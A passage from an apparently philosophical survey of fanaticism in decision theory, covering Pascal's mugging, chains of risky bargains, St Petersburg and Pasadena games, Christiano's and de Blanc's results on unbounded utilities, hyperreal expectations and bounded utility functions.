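The prize can be finite. If a blissful life counts for as much as a life saved, any finite number of blissful lives above 10¹⁰⁰ outweighs the one death from malaria, and any number above 10¹⁰⁹ outweighs a billion deaths. The problem therefore remains even if infinite value is impossible. It also remains if nobody is likely to offer such a prize, because fanaticism is a claim about how good the gamble would be if somebody did.

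In the version of Pascal's mugging that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2007, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. In Bostrom's 2009 version, the mugger promises a reward instead. Wilkinson calls it a compelling argument against being fanatical about your own good.

Suppose losing your money would be as bad as losing one happy day, and you think there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that the mugger can extend your life. He promises you 10¹⁶ more happy days, so your expected gain is ten days. If you lower your estimate to one in 10²⁰, he raises his promise to 10²¹ days, which keeps your expected gain at ten days.

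A natural reply is that bigger promises are less believable. This protects you only if your probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, so that the chance of receiving V days never rises above 1/V. That may be the right way to treat muggers, but it is a claim about evidence. It doesn't show that fanaticism is false, because fanaticism is defined by whether some prize would be large enough when the probability is held fixed.

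Some real choices have the same structure. Russell notes that people have to decide between preventing malaria and slightly reducing the risk of disasters such as pandemics. Russell also cites Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10²³ biological humans. An existential catastrophe would wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically limit its potential. On Bostrom's most conservative figures, all of them finite, lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one in 10²⁴ would be better than directly saving 100,000 lives.

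Many people think these examples refute fanaticism. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results give us reason not to reject fanaticism too quickly, but they aren't evidence for it, because people who can't tell 1 in 100 from 1 in a million could be giving remote chances too much weight or too little.

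### A chain of good bargains

A better reason to hesitate is that rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other judgements that seem just as secure. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering further swaps, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

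| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so each looks well worth taking. But if you accept all 50,000, you give up a guaranteed year and will almost certainly die that night.

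The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose that whenever a gamble's probability falls by 0.1%, some large enough increase in the prize makes the new gamble better. You can then start from any sure good and build a chain of improvements that makes the probability as small as you like. Getting down to one in a trillion takes 27,618 steps, and smaller reductions would take more. If "better than" is transitive, the final gamble is better than the original sure good, so positive fanaticism follows.

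Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to rank risky prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness:** their name for what is essentially positive fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** however strictly we define a slight drop in probability, there is some prize and some slight drop in the chance of winning it that no finite increase in the prize can make up for.
- **Non-transitivity:** some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

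In the devil's game, each property means giving up one of three attractive judgements.

| Theory | Every swap is an improvement | "Better than" is transitive | The last ticket is no better than the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | Accepts | Accepts | Denies |
| Timid | Denies | Accepts | Accepts |
| Non-transitive | Accepts | Denies | Accepts |

A timid theory has to stop the chain somewhere. The bounded utility function from earlier is v/(100 + |v|), where v is the number of happy years, and its ceiling is 1. Someone who maximises this utility accepts five swaps, which gives them a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. They refuse the sixth, which offers a 99.4% chance of a million years, and they would still refuse it if it offered any larger finite number of years. The fifth ticket has an expected utility of about 0.994016, while a ticket with probability 0.999⁶ can't be worth more than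 0.994015. Other bounded functions also stop the chain, though not necessarily at the same swap.

You might defend the refusal by saying that 100,000 happy years are too valuable to put at even slight risk. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a series of changes to a gamble, each of which risks only a small loss. A raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. The first change raises the prize to 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. The second raises the usual prize to 100,000 and lowers the rare one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the usual prize is 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and the rare one is zero.

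Overall, the chance of saving anybody has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. Each change loses one life in a case with a probability of 0.1%, but saves ten times as many lives in a case with a probability of 9.9%. Anyone who accepts transitivity and thinks the final raffle is no better than the original has to say that at least one of those changes was not an improvement.

The devil could also repeatedly offer to replace a risk of suffering with a slightly higher risk of a much shorter period of suffering. Refusing such an offer would be negative timidity. Beckstead and Thomas think this is even harder to defend, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

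They mostly set aside giving up transitivity, although they acknowledge that their arguments could be read as support for doing so. An obvious practical drawback is that someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, would pay a small fee for every swap and then pay again to return to the start.

### People in a distant galaxy

Another argument for fanaticism starts from separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice don't influence which option is better. It adds a strong form of impartiality, on which only the total number of happy lives matters, wherever they are lived. Beckstead and Thomas use these ideas to argue against timidity, and Russell gives a shorter argument that leads directly to fanaticism.

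His version also uses stochastic dominance. One prospect is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. We can apply this test without calculating expected values.

In a small example of his construction, you can create one happy life for certain or take a 1/4 chance of creating five. A distant galaxy contains between zero and four happy lives, depending on the same events that decide your gamble.

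| Probability | 4/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lives here if you play safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lives here if you gamble | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total if you play safe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total if you gamble | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Either choice guarantees a total of at least one life. The chance of at least two is 13/16 if you gamble and 12/16 if you play safe. The gamble's chance is also higher by 1/16 for totals of at least three, four and five. By stochastic dominance, the gamble is better when we include the distant galaxy. Your choice doesn't affect that galaxy, so by separability the gamble is better without it too.

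The same method works for any probability above zero. If the chance is one in a million, a prize of 1,000,001 lives is enough to make the gamble better than one life for certain. The argument therefore gives almost exactly the threshold v/p, without assuming that we should maximise expected value.

The paper also shows that, in some cases, a timid theory implies that creating a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability would be no better, because of people who might exist in a galaxy nobody can reach. Beckstead and Thomas allow that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but they think violations this dramatic are not.

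### Russell's objection to separability

Russell nevertheless finds the argument unpersuasive, because stochastic dominance, separability and the strong form of impartiality cannot all hold if gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. He adapts the proof of this from work by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane.

Lottery W is a St Petersburg game that creates 2 happy lives if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer in each outcome (1, 3, 7 and so on). W is better than either X or Y by stochastic dominance. By separability, running W both here and in a distant galaxy is therefore better than running X here and Y there.

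But we can use one extra coin to link the lotteries. Let w be the number of lives that W creates.

| Extra coin | W here and W there | X here | Y there | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2w | 1 | 2w − 1 | 2w |
| Tails | 2w | 2w − 1 | 1 | 2w |

X still has the right probabilities. If the extra coin lands heads (probability 1/2), X creates 1 life. If it lands tails, X creates 3, 7, 15 and so on, with overall probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The same is true of Y with heads and tails reversed. Yet X and Y together always create as many lives as two copies of W, so the two pairs must be equally good.

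We could respond by limiting separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. This limited principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, and it still supports the argument for fanaticism, since the example with five lives has finitely many outcomes. Russell doubts that we have a good reason for this limit. The idea behind separability was that things we can't affect don't matter, which applies equally to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

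His doubt is reasonable, because a failure in infinite cases reduces our confidence in the finite principle. But such a failure doesn't show that the principle is false. Pareto and full impartiality also contradict each other only when infinity is involved, and most people wouldn't give up either of them for finite worlds.

We could instead keep separability in full and give up the strong form of impartiality. Suppose the value of what happens here and the value of what happens far away are each bounded above and below, and we add them. Distant events then never change the ranking of local options. But if the value far away is already close to its upper bound, no improvement there can make up for a large loss here, so it matters where people live. The total is also bounded, so this view rejects fanaticism.

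Russell also examines Wilkinson's argument from uncertainty about the distant past. It relies on the principle that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. He proves that this principle and stochastic dominance together imply that fanaticism is false, so they can't support it. A weaker principle that covers only finitely many possible discoveries does support a kind of fanaticism, given further assumptions, including that a known number of people elsewhere should not affect our ranking.

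One of his examples shows how this happens. Let a world with n happy lives have utility −1/2ⁿ. This utility has a ceiling of 0, so it avoids positive fanaticism. Adding ten known lives elsewhere divides every utility by 2¹⁰, which leaves all rankings unchanged. The function extends to worlds where bad lives outnumber good ones if n can be negative. A world with n = −10 then has utility −1,024, and one with n = −30 has utility of about −1.07 billion. The ceiling on good outcomes has therefore led to extreme negative fanaticism. Someone who maximises this utility would choose ten miserable lives for certain over a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of thirty and otherwise an empty world.

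Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Broad versions of the principles count against it and narrower versions count for it, and he thinks every consistent combination is very strange.

### Each person's own chances

In the monograph *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) rejects both fanaticism and the most comprehensive forms of its opposite, and argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes in between. He thinks the chain of bargains weakens the intuitive case against fanaticism, because it shows that avoiding fanaticism is counterintuitive too. But he finds another argument more compelling, which assumes that two prospects are equally good if every person has the same chances of the same lives under both.

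A simple version involves two million people who will die without help. One option saves two of them, chosen at random. Another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of survival either way, so the options are equally good. Saving two people for certain is better than saving one, so a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million is also better than saving one for certain. Similar reasoning works for smaller chances and larger guaranteed benefits.

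Tarsney isn't persuaded, partly because the argument requires us to identify the same person in different possible outcomes, and he doubts that there is any deep fact about which merely possible person is which. He also offers a counterexample in which a black hole will destroy life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two spacecraft designed to let a few people settle elsewhere. The designs depend on rival physical theories that are equally likely to be true. If the first theory is true, only the first design works, and the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. If the second is true, only the second works, and there is probably no other intelligent life.

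Each person has the same chances under either design. Tarsney still thinks it is reasonable to prefer the second, because intelligent life would then very probably survive somewhere whichever theory is true. With the first design, there is an even chance that the universe will be left with almost no intelligent life.

Someone who adds up the value of lives will be indifferent between the designs, since humanity's survival adds the same amount whether or not there are civilisations elsewhere. Preferring the second design also means letting distant civilisations affect what we should do here, which violates separability. The example therefore counts against the argument only for people who already think the overall goodness of the world matters, apart from how much each choice adds.

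Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, is more confident that we can reject fanaticism. He argues that some arguments for it cause trouble only for the less plausible moderate theories, and others raise difficulties that fanatics also face. Russell's contradiction seems to be one of these shared difficulties, because anyone who accepts stochastic dominance for infinite gambles, fanatic or not, has to limit separability or give up the strong form of impartiality.

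## Gambles whose expected value is infinite or undefined

Russell's contradiction used the St Petersburg game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced it in 1713. You win $2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so if every dollar is worth as much to you as the last, the expected value is

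½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible prize adds $1 to the game's expected value. If the game stopped after 20 tosses and paid nothing when no heads had appeared, its expected value would be $20. With a limit of 1,000 tosses it would be $1,000, and with no limit it is infinite. Yet you have only a 1 in 64 chance of winning more than $100.

Suppose you get to play only if another coin lands heads. Each possible prize then adds 50 cents to the expected value, and ½ + ½ + ½ + … is also infinite. Under ordinary arithmetic, a half chance of playing therefore has the same expected value as playing for certain. So do a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing and a version of the game with $1,000 added to every prize. The example of chocolate on the endless street had the same problem, but here the infinity comes from a list of possible outcomes, only one of which will happen.

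Stochastic dominance can rank the half chance below the whole game, because the whole game has twice the chance of reaching each prize. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney proposes it as a general principle for choosing under uncertainty, partly because it doesn't need expectations. On its own, it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, it can't rank a half chance of the game against a sure $3, because the $3 is more likely to give you at least $3 and the gamble is more likely to give you at least $4.

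### The Pasadena game

Some gambles have no expected value, finite or infinite. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, you win $2ⁿ/n when n is odd and lose that amount when n is even.

| Tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in dollars | +2 | −2 | +8/3 | −4 | +32/5 | −32/3 | … |
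| Payment × probability | +1 | −1/2 | +1/3 | −1/4 | +1/5 | −1/6 | … |

If you add the bottom row from left to right, the total approaches 0.69. If you take two losses after every gain, it approaches 0.35, and if you take two gains before every loss, it approaches 1.04. You can reach any total you like by choosing the right order, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses.

A casino could offer the same payments with the same chances by spinning a wheel that has the payments in a different order. So if only the payments and their chances matter, there is no reason to prefer the sum of 0.69 that comes from adding in order of tosses, even if that order may seem natural. A few comparisons are still easy, even between games with no expected value. For example, adding a dollar to every payment makes the game better by stochastic dominance.

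Continuous quantities can cause the same problem. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink so slowly that its average depends on how you extend its range to infinity. The average is 0 if you extend the range equally far on both sides of zero, but it approaches about 0.22 if you extend it twice as far to the right as to the left.

### Christiano's proof

Perhaps a theory could avoid these problems by comparing gambles directly, without giving them numbers. In 2022 Paul Christiano proved that this isn't enough. He starts with a relation A < B, meaning that prospect A is worse than prospect B. He doesn't assume that every pair is comparable, or even that the relation is transitive. If ½A + ½B means an even chance of A or B, the weak version of his result says that these three conditions contradict one another:

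- **Antisymmetry:** A < B and B < A are never both true.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless list of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, such that X₀ < ½X₀ + ½X₁, and Xₖ < ½X₀ + ½Xₖ₊₁ for every k from 1 upward. Roughly, each outcome on the list is more than twice as good as the one before.
- **Dominance:** if Aᵢ < Bᵢ for every i, and the probabilities pᵢ add up to one, then Σ pᵢAᵢ < Σ pᵢBᵢ. Improving every part of a gamble improves the gamble.

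Suppose the baseline is worth 0 and the outcomes on the list are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. A gamble offers these values with the probabilities below. We then replace each value with a 50% chance of the next value and a 50% chance of 0.

| Value in the gamble | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Replacement: an even chance of nothing or | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | … |
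| Overall chance of that larger value | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | … |

Every replacement is an improvement, since an even chance of 3 is better than a sure 1, and so on. By dominance, the new gamble must be better. But it offers a 1/4 chance of 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on, with nothing otherwise. Those are exactly the chances we started with. In symbols:

X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + …

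< ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₃) + …

= ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + … = X∞

The gamble is worse than itself, which antisymmetry forbids.

You could reject dominance by saying that all gambles of this kind are equally good, or that we can't compare them. This is harder with the strong version, which needs only weak dominance, a principle that compares a gamble with a fixed outcome. Under weak dominance, a gamble is better than some outcome X if every part of it is better than X, and worse than X if every part is worse. But the strong version also requires value to be unbounded in both directions.

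Let the values be 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Each value is half as likely as the one before it. The table groups the outcomes in two ways and gives the expected value if the result falls in each group.

| How we group the values | First group | Second group | Third group | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3), (9, −27), (81, −243), … | −1/3 | −3 | −27 | … |
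| (1), (−3, 9), (−27, 81), … | +1 | +1 | +9 | … |

Every group in the top row is worse than nothing, so by weak dominance the gamble is worse than nothing. Every group in the bottom row is better than nothing, so the same gamble is also better than nothing. The general condition is an endless alternation of gains Gₖ and losses Lₖ with X₀ < G₁ and

⅔Gₖ + ⅓Lₖ < X₀ < ⅔Lₖ + ⅓Gₖ₊₁

for every k. Each loss is bad enough to outweigh the gain before it at half the probability, and the next gain is large enough to do the same to the loss.

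Christiano later returned to the case where only gains are unlimited. He weakened dominance to "at least as good as", and added transitivity and the requirement that a mixture of a worse prospect and a better one ranks strictly between them. These conditions also conflict with unbounded utilities. The mixture requirement rules out calling all infinite gambles equally good, because a half chance of such a gamble would then be as good as the gamble itself.

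Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, though he grants that people can't just decide to care less about enormous outcomes. For people whose utilities are unbounded, he suggests no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

### Lin's tickets

All these proofs apply dominance reasoning to infinitely many possibilities at once. Someone who ranks finite gambles by expected value might still reject this step because infinite cases are strange. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) argues that rejecting it is harder than it seems, because the usual arguments for dominance over finitely many possibilities also support dominance over infinitely many.

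Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally and ranks finite gambles by expected value. She also prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. A ticket for the St Petersburg game is worth more than $n to her for every n, because she prefers it to the version that stops after n tosses, which is worth $n. But it is worth less to her than anything she values above every finite sum, such as true love, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite amount. So no sure thing could be a fair price for it. Adding infinite numbers to the scale, including hyperreals, doesn't help, because a guaranteed infinite amount would also be better than the ticket's payout however the coin landed.

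Lin can also lose money and get nothing in return. She has ticket A for a St Petersburg game. A stranger offers her $100 and ticket B, for a separate game with the same rules, in exchange for A. The trip to make the swap costs $50. Since the tickets offer the same chances, the trip looks worthwhile, so she goes. When she reaches the stranger's door, she learns that ticket B has won $16. Her own game is still undecided, so she values A above every finite sum, including the $116 on offer. She goes home with A, $50 poorer than if she had stayed there. She would have done the same whatever finite prize B had won.

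Lin can lose money even if she plans ahead. In another version, the stranger will visit Lin, tell her what A has won, and offer to swap it for B if she pays $100. Lin can avoid the visit by paying $50. She foresees that she will accept the swap whatever A has won, and that having B and paying $100 is worse than keeping A and paying $50. So she pays $50 to avoid free information, although she could have let the stranger visit, refused the swap, and kept A without paying anything. She could resolve in advance to refuse the swap, but Russell and Isaacs think this amounts to ignoring decision theory after the first choice.

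Lin violates the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose the possibilities are divided into a finite or endless list of cases, each with some probability. Under the principle, if B is at least as good as A in every case, B is at least as good overall, and if B is also better in some case, it is better overall. Lin prefers A given any result for B, and B given any result for A, so under the principle she would have to prefer each ticket to the other.

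Nobody is likely to run this scheme, since the stranger would need to be able to pay prizes of any size. But defenders of expected value use equally idealised schemes to argue against people who violate the finite version of the principle. If Lin's losses give her no reason to change her preferences, then the losses in those schemes are weaker evidence for expected value, which many people rely on when they accept fanatical conclusions. Some philosophers dismiss all such arguments because they think rationality applies to each choice separately, not to sequences of choices. Russell and Isaacs reply that this view also gives up the argument in finite cases.

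Their principle allows infinite value, but it rules out any endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to a fixed baseline. Maggie, another of their examples, can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home. She always prefers a higher chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. Her preferences satisfy the principle because they have only two levels of value above staying home. But she would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for a one-in-a-trillion chance of the aquarium, so avoiding Lin's troubles does not by itself stop tiny chances from outweighing guaranteed benefits.

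### Jupiter and Saturn

The same gambles also cause trouble for impartially adding up value across people. The argument for fanaticism that Tarsney finds most compelling assumes Anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if everyone has the same chances of the same lives under both. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, proves that Anteriority conflicts with stochastic dominance, given some modest assumptions. One is that it doesn't matter which of two people has a given level of welfare. Another is that adding two people at some level can make a world better or worse.

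In the example that illustrates the proof, God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, which takes n tosses, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. The representative of Saturn has set the blue button to create 2ⁿ people there. You must set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. Suppose all these lives would be equally good.

| Total number of people created | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
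|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance if you choose red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Chance if you choose blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

If you choose red, God creates 2ⁿ people on one of the two planets. If you choose blue, God creates either 2ⁿ people on each planet or nobody. Every possible person has the same chance of existing either way, so by Anteriority the choices are equally good. But red replaces blue's half chance of nobody with a half chance of two good lives, so red is better by stochastic dominance.

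All the populations here are finite, and no life needs to be extraordinarily good. Goodsell concludes that Anteriority is false. The example also violates separability, because what you should do on Jupiter depends on which button Saturn's representative chose, even though neither planet can affect the other.

The argument needs infinitely many possible people. A weaker Anteriority, for prospects with finitely many possible people, is consistent with the assumptions used so far. It still conflicts with adding up welfare if lives can be good without limit. Suppose Ann and Bob are certain to exist, and coin tosses give them both welfare 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. In a rival prospect, an extra coin toss picks one of them to get 2ⁿ⁺¹ while the other gets 2. Each still has a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on. Yet their combined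 welfare is 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 instead of 2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 2 higher for every value of n. A limit on how good one life can be would remove this example but not the one with the planets.

### Leaving the gambles out

People who replied to Christiano pointed out that unbounded value alone doesn't produce a contradiction. His proofs also require preferences over every probability distribution, including ones that spread probability over infinitely many ever larger prizes. If we allow only gambles whose expected values converge, his proof using outcomes worth 0, 1, 3, 9 and so on no longer applies. Ordinary decision theory still works for the remaining gambles, because a mixture of finitely many of them also has a finite expected value. Value can then be unbounded as long as very good and very bad outcomes are sufficiently unlikely.

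A simpler restriction allows only gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano finds this restriction hard to reconcile with the belief that the universe could be in infinitely many states. He gives the example of parents deciding how to raise a child. If the child might face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many outcomes, the parents' decision has infinitely many possible outcomes.

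Requiring finite expected values avoids that difficulty but strongly restricts what you can believe. If there is any probability p above zero that your choice leads to a St Petersburg game, your expected value includes the sum p + p + p + …, which is infinite however small p is. To keep it finite, you would have to rule out such games completely, or think that long ones become less likely faster than their prizes grow. Whether reasonable beliefs can meet this condition depends partly on how we should assign probabilities to theories of the world.

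### Priors that favour simple programs

The universal distribution does not have this property, because a short program has a large weight and can describe an enormous reward. Theoretical designs for artificial intelligence such as AIXI use such distributions as priors, the probabilities they start with before seeing evidence.

A theorem by de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, makes the problem exact. An agent faces an unknown environment that takes in whole numbers and returns whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and wants the expected utility of a new one. The conditions are:

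- **On the hypotheses:** every computable rule that fits the results so far has a probability above zero.
- **On the prior:** some computable function gives a positive lower bound on each rule's probability, based on a program for that rule. The prior itself need not be computable.
- **On the utility function:** for every output y, the absolute value of its utility, |U(y)|, is at least as large as |Ū(y)|, where Ū is some unbounded computable function.

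Any unbounded computable utility function meets the last condition, because it can serve as its own Ū. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined.

We can restate the proof in terms of bits. Let B(n) be the largest number that any program of at most n bits can print before halting. B eventually outgrows every computable function f. Suppose instead that f(n) is at least B(n) for some very large n. A program could then compute f(n) and print f(n) + 1, which is larger than B(n). The program would need a fixed number of bits for f and roughly log n bits to specify n, so it would be shorter than n bits, which contradicts the definition of B(n).

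Take the program that prints B(n) and build a hypothesis around it. The hypothesis matches every observation so far, and on the new input it returns the first output for which |Ū| is at least B(n). These instructions add some fixed number of bits, c, so the hypothesis has a weight of at least 1/2ⁿ⁺ᶜ. Its contribution to expected utility therefore has an absolute value of at least

B(n) / 2ⁿ⁺ᶜ

Since 2ⁿ⁺ᶜ is computable, B(n) eventually outgrows it. The sum therefore contains infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it does not converge.

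Evidence can't rule out these hypotheses, because each one agrees with everything observed so far. In an unfinished note called *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, for example, a program replays every experience you have had, then creates m↑↑↑m long and happy lives. When m is 3, the number of lives is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below. The note calculates that specifying m takes about log m bits on top of a large fixed number, so the hypothesis's weight falls only in proportion to 1/m. The fixed bits make every one of these hypotheses very improbable, but they only divide the expected-value sum by a constant, so it still diverges.

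In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proves a second theorem that extends the result to whole policies. An agent alternates between acting and perceiving forever, and its utility depends on the whole sequence of perceptions. If some program can find opening stretches of perceptions that guarantee utility above any given number, every policy's expected utility is +∞ or undefined. If some program can find opening stretches that guarantee utility below any given number, every policy's expected utility is −∞ or undefined. If both conditions hold, it is undefined for every policy, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

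The assumption that only perceptions matter is questionable. De Blanc compares it to caring about seeing your family instead of caring about your family, and notes that the proof doesn't cover utility functions that depend on the world itself. The theorem also doesn't apply to some uncomputable utility functions. For example, if a sequence's utility equals the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but its expected value is finite. Another option is to leave some computable environments out of the prior. De Blanc suggests that bounding utility may be the simplest approach, since it guarantees that the expectations converge.

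The theorem also limits the reply that bigger promises are less believable. A prior can make the sum converge by reducing the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to the value at stake. But such a prior violates the theorem's condition, so along some hypotheses the probabilities must shrink faster than any computable function of the program could track. That may be defensible, but it departs much further from ordinary simplicity priors than doubting a stranger's promise does.

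### Hyperreal expectations

Ord instead thinks infinite expectations cause trouble because we use a single symbol, ∞, for sums that differ in size, and that using numbers that distinguish these sums removes this reason for bounding utility. His hyperreal method represents a sum by the sequence of its running totals, so it applies to expected values as well as to endless streets.

| Gamble | Running totals | Hyperreal expectation |
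|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg game | 1, 2, 3, … | ω |
| Half chance of the game | ½, 1, 3/2, … | ω/2 |
| Game with every prize doubled | 2, 4, 6, … | 2ω |
| Game with $1 added to every prize | 3/2, 11/4, 31/8, … | ω + 1, less an infinitesimal |

A half chance of playing the game now ranks below playing it for certain. Adding a dollar to every prize raises the game's value by infinitesimally less than a dollar, because the probabilities of the first n results add up to slightly less than one. Someone can therefore keep an unbounded scale of value and still choose sensibly between many infinite gambles.

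The method doesn't make Christiano's conditions consistent. In his gamble worth 0, 1, 3, 9 and so on, the running totals are 0, 1/4, 5/8 and so on for the original, and 1/4, 5/8, 19/16 and so on if we add up the replacements one at a time. The second sequence is always one step ahead and represents a larger number, although both describe the same chances of the same values. To give the gamble a single expectation, we must fix an order for its outcomes, and then improving every part of a gamble no longer guarantees that the gamble as a whole is better.

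Gambles with unlimited gains and losses are even harder to evaluate. The Pasadena game is worth 0.69, give or take an infinitesimal, when its terms are added in order of tosses, but it has different values in other orders. Christiano's gamble alternates gains and losses, so its running totals swing by growing amounts: 1/2, −1/4, 7/8, −13/16 and so on. Ord's preferred test makes it indeterminate whether this gamble is better than nothing, because the answer depends on the ultrafilter. This avoids the contradiction but gives no guidance on whether to accept the gamble.

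Hyperreals could also represent the infinite expectations that De Blanc's priors would give, if the hypotheses were put in some fixed order. But the record-breaking hypotheses would keep dominating the running totals, and no program could work out in general how large their contributions are.

Fanaticism remains in any case. Hyperreal expectations agree with ordinary ones for finite gambles, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the St Petersburg game is better than any finite sum. A small chance of a larger gamble can also be better than the St Petersburg game itself. If the prizes were 3ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, the contributions to the expected value would be 3/2, 9/4, 27/8 and so on. Their running total would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of n, which is the St Petersburg game's total after n terms. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the game with larger prizes is therefore better than playing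 the St Petersburg game for certain.

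## Capping value or ignoring small probabilities

Hyperreal expectations leave fanaticism in place because they leave value unbounded. People who want to avoid fanaticism but still care about a world's total value usually either cap how much the total can matter or ignore outcomes with very small probabilities. Anyone who does either and keeps transitivity will be timid in some cases. Measure-weighted value is also capped, but by the weights on places rather than by a function of the total.

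### A ceiling on the total

Let x be the number of good lives at stake, and let K be 10¹⁰, or ten billion. One way to cap value is to maximise the expectation of

v(x) = 1 − e^(−x/K)

| Good lives, x | 0 | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(x) | 0 | 0.00995 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 0.999955 |

When x is far below K, v(x) is very close to x/K, so the cap makes almost no difference to ordinary choices. Someone who caps value this way would still choose a one-in-1,000 chance of saving two million lives over saving 1,000 lives for certain.

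The cap matters for small chances of huge prizes. Because no outcome can be worth more than 1, nobody with this cap would trade a sure 10⁸ lives, worth 0.00995, for less than about a 1% chance of anything. They would also prefer one sure life to any prize with a chance below one in ten billion.

If 10¹¹ lives are already assured, they are worth 0.999955, which leaves only 0.000045 for every possible further gain. A gamble with a 1 in 20,000 risk of losing everything is worth less than 0.99995, so the agent refuses it even if success would multiply the number of lives by a trillion, which is an example of timidity.

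A larger K only moves the problem to larger numbers. If K is 10²⁰, the same refusal occurs at 10²¹ lives, and a one-in-a-billion chance of 10¹⁸ lives now counts as better than a certain 10⁸. We can't work out which K to use from the value of a life.

Caps also affect choices in which no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first bet gives you 10¹⁰ more years of happy life and the second gives you 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, you suffer an hour of misery with the first and an hour and one second with the second. If 10¹⁰ years already take you extremely close to the cap, the extra second of misery can outweigh all the extra years, in which case you should choose the first bet.

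The function v has no floor for bad outcomes, so it leads to the same extreme negative fanaticism as Russell's −1/2ⁿ. If a miserable life counts as −1, someone who maximises v would accept 70 billion miserable lives for certain to avoid a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of a trillion such lives.

To fix this, we can use a function with a floor as well, such as

v(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

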